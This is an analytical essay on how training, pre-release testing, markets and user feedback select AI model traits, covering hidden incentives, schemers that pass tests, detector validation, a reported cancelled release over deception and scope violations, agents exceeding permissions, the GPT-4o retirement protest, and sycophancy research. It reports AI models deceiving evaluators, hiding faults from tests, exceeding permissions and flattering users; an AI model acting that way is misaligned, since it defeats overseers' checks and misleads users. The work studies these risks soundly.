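Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this problem with small learning programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes its own future inputs. For example, a news service that must predict its readers' clicks can learn their tastes better, or it can make their tastes more predictable. The incentive to change readers' tastes is hidden if the algorithm doesn't act on it.

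The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, then randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Copying the best learner's weights is much like starting the next generation of candidates from the last winner.

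In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance, σ², from the error at the next step. This lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than about 0.25, but it benefits only a learner that gets credit for the later step.

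The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, and its reward is

R = [1 if it cooperated last time] − [½ if it cooperates now] − ½.

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round, intending it to defect. Cooperation was a sign that the learner was giving up points now to improve its future circumstances, the behaviour they wanted to keep hidden.

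With ordinary training, the learners almost never used the hidden incentive in either test. With the outer loop and a large population, they often did, although the reward was the same and only the way of choosing among learners had changed. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more common.

Part of the reason is that earlier cooperation has time to improve a learner's position before the last round of an interval, so the learner scores well when the outer loop compares the population. However, the effect appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. The researchers suspect that learners that cooperate now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so they tend to be in favourable circumstances when they are compared. Something similar could happen in an A/B test if users had grown used to the current model and gave higher ratings to a candidate that resembled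 it.

Ordinary training, without an outer loop, can also lead a learner to use the hidden incentive. This happened in three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In those runs the learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

To counter this, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. If one learner makes its environment easier, another benefits, so the first has no advantage when the outer loop compares them. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. However, with ten learners and copying after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. A company could try the equivalent by moving users between versions every day during an A/B test.

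The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. There, showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and after a few hundred steps the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Some drift was built into the simulation, and the outer loop increased it only among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy.

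The experiment used tiny programs in artificial settings and compared far more generations than any company releases, so it doesn't show that A/B tests on chatbots have this effect. But a developer can't assume that a model lacks an incentive just because the reward signal doesn't create it, since choosing among versions can also create incentives.

### Motives that lead to release

Christiano's concern about influence-seeking systems raises the question of what motives would make a model likely to survive both training and review. The AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris address it with the behavioural selection model, which treats a system as a collection of cognitive patterns, the parts of its processing that influence what it does. Their model predicts that a pattern will be more common in released systems if the behaviour it causes leads developers to keep it during training and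 testing.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three main families of AI motivations. Fitness-seekers want selection, or something closely connected to it such as reward, for its own sake. Schemers want to be selected because release would give them power to pursue some other long-term goal. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives that happened to work in training, such as wanting to say things that please the user.

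Before release, a developer can see the same behaviour from a reward-seeking model, a schemer and a kludge. For example, all three might write the expected answer directly into a program when they find a faulty test. The reward-seeking model does it for the score, the schemer to avoid being changed before release, and the kludge out of habit. After release, the schemer might try to disable oversight, while the kludge would probably keep cheating in the same ways and be unlikely to carry out a plan unlike anything in its training.

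When developers choose among finished candidates, they may reject the models whose motives are easiest to notice. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes one way to detect such motives, an "honest test" in which the developer truthfully offers a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated computer system. A model that wants only immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developer then decides not to release it. A model that wants to influence what happens after release should decline, because accepting would get it rejected. The test therefore filters out the reward-seeking model but not the influence-seeking one.

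It isn't clear that ordinary training would produce the more cautious model. If high reward always leads to selection during training, a model doesn't need the ability to sacrifice reward for a better chance of release, and that ability might fade. Evaluations before release add a separate pressure to perform well under review, which could preserve the ability. The same reasoning applies to schemers.

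These arguments assume that at least one candidate is suitable. If a developer trains ten models and all are reward-seekers, rejecting them all doesn't create an influence-seeker. But if the developer then changes the training to get rid of the failures, the changes might produce models that are better at avoiding detection. Redwood Research thinks competition makes this likely, because a company that keeps finding misaligned models must release one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind.

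Nobody has shown that released language models contain fitness-seekers of the idealized kinds the behavioural selection model describes. Redwood Research itself says that they are far from certain to arise and that real motives will be mixed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also notes that the theory leaves out how AI systems' motives might change as the systems reflect on them, which could turn out to be the main influence. It adds that culture explains much about people that selection in the distant past does not.

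### Testing candidates without training on the test

How developers use their tests partly determines whether rejecting candidate versions makes misalignment harder to detect. MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that rejecting models that fail a test is much safer than training models to pass it.

In his example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues what its developers intend, but only 10 per cent of them work. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because a small change in weights would turn any misaligned model that fails it into one that passes.

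If the developer penalizes failure during training, the easiest way for gradient updates to remove the penalty is probably to make that small change, which leaves the model misaligned but able to pass. The chance that the finished model is aligned therefore stays at about 10 per cent. This is MacDermott's intuition, and nobody can be sure which path training would take.

Suppose the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. Half of the models that pass are aligned, so the test raises the chance that the chosen model is aligned from 10 to 50 per cent. On average, the developer would have to train between five and six models to get one that passed.

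MacDermott compares this with giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first who can, and that person probably speaks French. Bob announces the same question in advance on a poster, so people can prepare, and the first person to see it looks up the translation.

The argument has several limits, some of which MacDermott acknowledges. After a failure, developers usually use the previous scores to decide what to try next rather than picking new ideas at random, so their search can gradually adapt to the test. MacDermott thinks that in practice this causes much less trouble than training on the test directly. A poor test also helps very little. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2 per cent of those that pass are aligned.

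A commenter pointed out another weakness. The example assumes that each idea has an independent chance of working, whereas alignment might be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. An extreme version of the example shows how much this matters. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does, and that the test makes its mistakes independently each time. The odds that a model is aligned, after k failures followed by one pass, are

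(1/9) × (1/9)ᵏ × 9 = (1/9)ᵏ.

If the first model passes, it has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, as before. If one model fails and the next passes, the chance drops to 10 per cent, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1 per cent. In MacDermott's original case, the developer can keep trying and still trust the model that eventually passes, but here each rejection is a reason to doubt the whole approach.

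*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that neither method always wins. It writes the odds that a model is aligned (A) after passing a test (T) as

odds(A given T) = [P(T given A) / P(T given not A)] × odds(A).

Training on a test can make it worse at detecting misaligned models, because more of them learn to pass. But practising the right behaviour early may also make a model more likely to turn out aligned. If early training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models to 60 per cent, the developer would still do better than the 50 per cent it got by holding the test back. It is unknown whether training could do this, but according to the reply it might if models acquire lasting values before they are capable enough to fake them.

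The reply also considers a case in which each training run costs $10 billion and a company might be willing to discard only a few. It recommends using good tests on runs that the developer is prepared to throw away, to learn which training ideas are bad. This is better than testing random ideas until one passes, but it also makes the developer's choices depend more on the test.

Redwood Research also warns that a test kept out of training can become unreliable, because another change to the training process could make models more likely to behave well only when they might be under evaluation. If a candidate suddenly starts passing, developers need to work out why. Training on a test still makes it lose its value faster than using it only to check candidates, and a company that revises its training after every failure will be somewhere between the two.

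### The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026 when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved on "model laziness", including the tendency to give up on hard tasks. But it fell short in staying within its authorized scope and telling users clearly what it had done. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than the earlier model in internal tests.

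OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test inspired by the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score evidently did not ensure that its successor would stay within scope in OpenAI's wider evaluations.

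Choosing candidates for persistence could also favour those that overreach, because a model that gives up less easily may be more likely to look for a way around a restriction. The results for GPT-6.1 Astra fit this explanation but don't establish it, because OpenAI may have changed many other things between the two models.

The case partly supports MacDermott. OpenAI found a problem when it tested a commercially valuable model before release, and it didn't put the model into ChatGPT. The case also bears on Christiano's worry that people will keep trusting systems that seem useful. In this case, a developer rejected a system that was more useful in one respect because it was less trustworthy in others.

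But OpenAI didn't abandon the work. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the company plans to keep the "base architecture" and run more reinforcement learning on it for later GPT-6 models. Strictly, an architecture is a model's design, not its weights. But reinforcement learning changes existing weights, so the phrase most likely means that OpenAI will reuse at least the pretrained weights.

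That differs from MacDermott's procedure, in which the developer discards the failed model and tries another idea. If OpenAI goes back to the base model and repeats post-training, it will lose whatever GPT-6.1 Astra learned in post-training but keep any tendency from pretraining. If it continues from the rejected model, it will keep much more. In either case, new reward signals aimed at deception and scope would train the model against the faults the tests found. This might remove the faults, or it might teach the model to hide them from similar tests, so a later pass would be weaker evidence than a pass by an unrelated candidate.

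OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both reached the company's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Those ratings measure capability and don't show whether the models are more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. The order of the releases makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that they share GPT-6.1 Astra's base model. If they do, the rejected model's pretraining reached the public about a month after that model's planned launch, with different post-training.

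## How customers and markets select among models

Customers' choices among released models can shape later ones. When customers move to a model they prefer, its developer gains revenue, which it can spend on computing power, and usage records, which it can study to plan the next version. Rivals see what sells and imitate it. After enough rounds, whatever attracted customers should become more common across the industry, even in models whose developers never train on user ratings.

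Market selection favours a trait of a model only if customers chose the model for that trait. People also pick a chatbot because it is cheap, because it came with their phone or because their employer bought it. A developer that copies the most popular model may be copying the manner of a product that people chose for its price.

### Why customers choose a model

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, put ChatGPT's market share at about 79 per cent, Google's Gemini at 12 per cent and Claude at under 1 per cent. They describe Gemini as part of a wider Google ecosystem. It earns almost no direct revenue, and Google's other businesses in effect subsidize it. When people use Gemini because it is built into a Google product they already have, Google learns little about whether they like its answers.

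Cohen and his co-authors also found that every major launch they tracked coincided with growth in the whole market and took few users from rivals. Claude's user base grows when OpenAI releases a model, and OpenAI's grows when Anthropic releases one. Selection can still happen without anyone switching. If one chatbot grows from 100 million users to 150 million while another grows from 100 million to 110 million, the first one's share of their combined users rises from 50 to about 58 per cent.

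Companies often buy models from several developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at large companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, 78 per cent of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44 per cent used Anthropic's, so at least a fifth probably used both. OpenAI received about 56 per cent of their spending on models, and the executives expected its share to fall to 53 per cent in 2026, when Anthropic and Google would have 18 per cent each.

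These figures come from a16z, an investor in OpenAI. BigDATAwire reported that Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, had put Anthropic ahead in mid-2025, with 32 per cent of the corporate market to OpenAI's 25 per cent. The two firms surveyed different companies at different times, and a16z left out AI coding start-ups, although coding accounted for much of Anthropic's growth. Neither ranking is reliable enough to show which company's models customers prefer.

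Both investors found that corporate customers change models slowly. Menlo reported that customers rarely switch vendors, and a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* describes rising switching costs. Many of OpenAI's customers still used older models, often because they had adopted them early and the models "work well enough", and only 46 per cent had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro in production. A customer who keeps an old version for a year takes part in very few rounds of selection, even if the developer releases new versions often.

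When companies do switch models, they most often cite security and safety (46 per cent), price (44 per cent), performance (42 per cent) and new capabilities (41 per cent), according to a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024). They cited price about as often as performance or capabilities, and a company that wants better data protection may be choosing a supplier more than a model. Sales figures combine all these reasons, so they are a noisy measure of any single trait.

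Revenue can respond much faster. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT's net revenue from mobile apps rose 22 per cent on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. That month's total was $20.3 million, a record at the time. Publicity probably explains some of the rise, since many of those customers are unlikely to have used the model before they paid.

### The protest over GPT-4o

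GPT-4o is the clearest case of users defending a version because of how it behaved. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, which Wu calculates is longer than any other default since the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT.

Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's staff answered questions on Reddit. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that, in one period after GPT-5's launch, 1,332 posts in Reddit's main ChatGPT forum (27.2 per cent of the total) complained about GPT-5, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. About 30 per cent of these posts also involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as using it as a companion or therapist.

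People protested GPT-4o's removal on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and complained about its personality. Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and said its sudden removal was a huge blow.

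Some of the anger was about losing the choice, regardless of the model's qualities. Lai found that posts describing the change as coercive were more likely to mention users' rights, though this kind of analysis can't establish what caused the protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, which may not represent the many users who said nothing in public.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models (quoted in Willison 2025). Within about a week, all paying users had GPT-4o in their menu by default, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. In a post quoted by Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model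 in Response to Outcry* (2025), he called the sudden removal a mistake and said some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Users' complaints brought GPT-4o back within days, before OpenAI could have learned much from subscription figures. Voice also gives a committed minority more influence than its share of sales would, so a model with a few devoted users can last longer than one that many people mildly like.

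Even after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who selected it did not always get its answers. In late September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 during a conversation on sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. Some users valued GPT-4o most for those conversations.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

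The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand for GPT-4o. Only paying users could select it, and a newer model was the default. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o. People who wanted it for emotional conversations also had less reason to choose it once the system might move them to another model. OpenAI's decisions therefore affected the usage figures it cited as a reason for retiring the model.

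Users protested again. Some called for petitions, and thousands of messages about GPT-4o came in during a live podcast with Altman. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Four days later, it also withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave programmers the same GPT-4o as ChatGPT. The newest fixed version programmers could still use dated from November 2024, so it lacked the changes OpenAI had made in the model's last year.

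The trait that users defended in GPT-4o partly carried over to later models. OpenAI said their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users a choice of styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users' reaction to one model thus affected later ones through what staff decided to build, and OpenAI didn't need to train on the protesters' conversations. OpenAI also didn't copy GPT-4o exactly. In August, TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported, Altman had promised a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

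### How one model's traits reach another

Market selection, like any selection, builds up a trait only if later models inherit it. Weights rarely pass between companies unless a developer publishes them, so traits usually spread between companies in other ways.

Distillation is the most direct way to copy a model's behaviour. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate answers collected from another, the teacher. Companies often use distillation to make a small, cheap model behave like their largest one. A rival can do the same by sending prompts to a commercial model and saving the replies, although developers' terms of service usually forbid it. In February 2026 some GPT-4o users tried to preserve their favourite model this way by training copies on their own computers.

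Models also learn from each other unintentionally, when chatbots' answers end up in pretraining data. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments. As an example outside AI of a winning design spreading to a competitor, he cites Microsoft, which replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

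How much a student model inherits from its teacher depends partly on whether they share a base model. In an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

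A company that distils an old version into a new one on the same base model might therefore pass on traits that nobody has noticed. A rival with a different base model is more likely to copy traits visible in the text, such as friendliness, layout or readiness to agree. Customers can also see and reward these traits, so copying between companies should spread an appealing manner more easily than a hidden motive.

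### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition among AI systems will eventually produce systems that act against people. His argument has three premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. These are the conditions for natural selection formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin.
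2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the circumstances that make animals cooperate are unlikely to make AI systems cooperate with people.

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", Dan Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether intentionally or not. In one example, some companies instruct their AI agents never to break the law, and less responsible companies tell theirs only not to get caught. The less restricted agents have more options and will generally do better, so rival companies copy the approach.

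The mathematics comes from the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w × Δz]/w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the factor by which each variant multiplies, and the bars mark averages. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes in the trait from one generation to the next. Suppose two chatbots have equal numbers of users, and one has a warmth of 0.8 and the other 0.4. In a year, the warmer one's user base grows by half, the other's stays the same, and neither chatbot's warmth changes. The covariance is 0.05 and the average growth factor is 1.25, so average warmth across users rises by 0.05/1.25 = 0.04, from 0.60 to 0.64.

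The warm chatbot could have grown just as much if its only advantage had been that it came installed on a popular phone. Hendrycks therefore adds, in an appendix, that the trait must help cause the faster spread. Market shares alone can't show that, so GPT-4o is better evidence than ChatGPT's 79 per cent share.

In the same appendix he predicted that people would form emotional bonds with charming AI systems and would be more likely to react with outrage to suggestions of destroying them. He counted such charm as selfish behaviour because it helps a system persist. Two years later GPT-4o's users behaved much as he had predicted, which could happen whether or not GPT-4o wanted to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

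### Domesticated models

In *The Selfish Machine*, the main published reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that meeting them doesn't settle who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Evolution favours selfishness when selection is blind. Hendrycks needs blind selection to reach his conclusion, but the conditions establish only selection in the broad sense, which includes deliberate breeding.

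Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated because people control their reproduction. Engineers designed GPT-5 rather than leaving it to evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. They have some understanding of what each change to a model will do, often make large changes at once, and can refuse to release a model that shows signs of deceit or power-seeking. Companies also borrow so much from one another that models' lines of descent become tangled, which makes the process even less like biological evolution. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

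Boudry and Friederich respond to the argument about competition by pointing out that markets can reward safety. Airlines have become much safer while competing for passengers, because customers care about safety, regulators set standards and accidents are expensive. Critch also acknowledges in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that races to higher safety standards have happened. But passengers can easily recognize a plane crash as a failure, whereas GPT-4o's users were defending something they enjoyed. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has a wider range of uses and its workings are harder to understand.

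Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that people under competitive pressure mostly choose AI systems that keep them competitive, and that if one developer rejects a selfish system, another may build it. Selection may also come too late, after people already depend on a system.

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o offer some support to both sides. The company acted like a breeder when it retired a model that its most devoted users wanted to keep. But it began to reverse its first attempt after only a day, and it built some of the same warmth into the next models. A developer has to satisfy its customers, so its foresight doesn't ensure that it selects for what is good for them. Still, warmth is very different from a drive for power, and nothing in the episode suggests that GPT-4o's successors became more selfish in the sense that worries Boudry and Friederich.

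A model that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a model would already have to be selfish, which is what the argument is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, they argue, models would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers responding effectively. They set aside other ways deception could arise, so their reply doesn't address Christiano's worry that ordinary training could produce an influence-seeking model within a single generation.

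They agree with Hendrycks that selection would favor selfish AI systems if those systems escaped human control and copied themselves while competing for computing power and money. Boudry repeated the warning in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he called Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whether machines or living things. He finds selection a firmer basis for concern than the theory that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power because power helps with almost every goal.

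## What happens when models are trained on user feedback

When customers buy or defend a model, they influence later models through decisions by the developer's staff. Training on user feedback is more direct because users' reactions become the reward signal.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, but most users never react to one. On Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a user would react. The Meta researchers collected a million responses from live conversations, labelled each one by whether the user had added a heart, and raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent to give the reward model enough examples to learn from. Given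 a response and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, the reward model estimates the probability of a heart. A language model can then use these estimates to train on responses that no user has seen.

Side-by-side choices show only which of two responses somebody preferred. Developers often turn them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the method behind Arena's rankings. It assumes that

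P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two responses. If 73 per cent of people prefer A, the reward model should learn to score A about one point higher than B.

Continuing a conversation, returning the next week and buying a product can also serve as yes-or-no labels. The longer the delay before the action, the harder it is to tell which response led to it. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as retention (whether a new user is still active in the second week) can be much harder to predict from responses. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. When the share of a user's first-day responses with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 per cent higher. That doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return, since people who already like a chatbot may both give more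 hearts and return more often.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28 per cent. If the starting rate was one message in a thousand, the larger gain is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

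Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the paper's offline tests, although its introduction says the gains came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly, and heavy optimization produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Farewells probably scored so well because users often add a heart when ending a friendly conversation. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request. This proxy optimization occurred after one round of training on hearts from real people.

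### Why approval differs from benefit

Users usually rate a response within moments of reading it, based on how it seemed to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why these ratings can reward harmful behaviour. People like answers that support their opinions, and they may rate advice before its consequences appear. They also can't see everything a system does, so a user may thank an assistant for booking a flight and only later discover that it didn't. A few users may reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

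The gap between approval and benefit appears in experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Some test questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Even when the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

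The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total, having published their plans in advance. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation with an AI model, which was randomly assigned to be either agreeable or more critical. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the other experiment, which used invented conflicts and a single written response.

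The participants still rated the quality of the agreeable responses about 9 per cent higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If a developer had used their ratings or their intention to return as a reward, training would have favoured the model that made them less willing to apologize. Nobody trained a model on these measures, so the study provides evidence about them as proxies but not about the effects of optimizing for them. It also measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, not whether they later apologized.

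Longer use doesn't seem to close the gap between what feels good to users and what helps them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic model consistently felt good in the moment. They gained no intellectual humility and felt no closer to the people in their lives, and over the three weeks they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A thumbs-up button would have recorded only the good feeling. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly attributes the company's flattering update to too much focus on short-term feedback.

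### How much preference training adds to agreement

Developers optimize for such preferences, but this doesn't always make a model more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when it does. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They compare the model before and after training on prompts in which the user states something false. In a simplified case where every agreeing response earns the reward r₁ and every correcting response earns r₀, their result becomes

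odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β(r₁ − r₀)),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

For example, suppose a model accepts a user's false claim 10 per cent of the time, and agreement scores one point more than correction. If the strength of training, β, is 1, the model will accept the claim about 23 per cent of the time after training. If β is 3, it will accept the claim about 69 per cent of the time. But if the original model accepted the claim only once in a million attempts, training with β at 3 would raise this to only about 20 in a million. Training amplifies a habit the model already has, so it has little effect when the model almost never accepts the claim.

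Agreement doesn't necessarily earn a higher reward just because people usually prefer it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response by 60 to 40 in nine out of ten comparisons, but reject it 99 times out of 100 in the tenth. The Bradley-Terry model averages the logarithms of the odds, so the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences and correction earns the higher reward. Developers who want honest models may therefore gain a lot from a few raters who know the subject well.

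To test whether real reward models favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen response became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and more accurate on the others. The test involved no users, and choosing among responses did not change the model's weights, though a version trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

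Two studies of open models suggest that much of the agreement is present before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three families of small models with a published checkpoint from each stage of training, and compared the checkpoints on three tests of sycophancy, making nine comparisons in all. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in four. In OLMo 3, one of the families, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check, so training on approval can't have been the only cause.

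In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", from dropping a correct answer after the user objects. Other tests often combine the two. They measured both behaviours in 13 checkpoints from the probability each model gave to every option in a multiple-choice question. Base models already deferred to claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, but they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model, even on questions where both had been equally sure.

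The two studies reached different results for base models. Yang and colleagues found that base models often abandoned correct answers under pressure. The tests differ enough to explain at least part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections and had another model judge free-form replies, and the base models' replies were often malformed. Yao and colleagues' post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show that human preferences are the cause.

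The mixed effect of preference training fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that rewards favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. Neither study of open models rules out a larger effect from live user feedback. Both used small models, and Yang and colleagues note that larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The small models may have learned their sycophancy from that data.

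Live feedback also differs in that the person rating the answer usually wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes rewards favor sycophantic answers more, since someone who believes a false claim is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it. An independent rater might not share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this conjecture.

### Learning which users to manipulate

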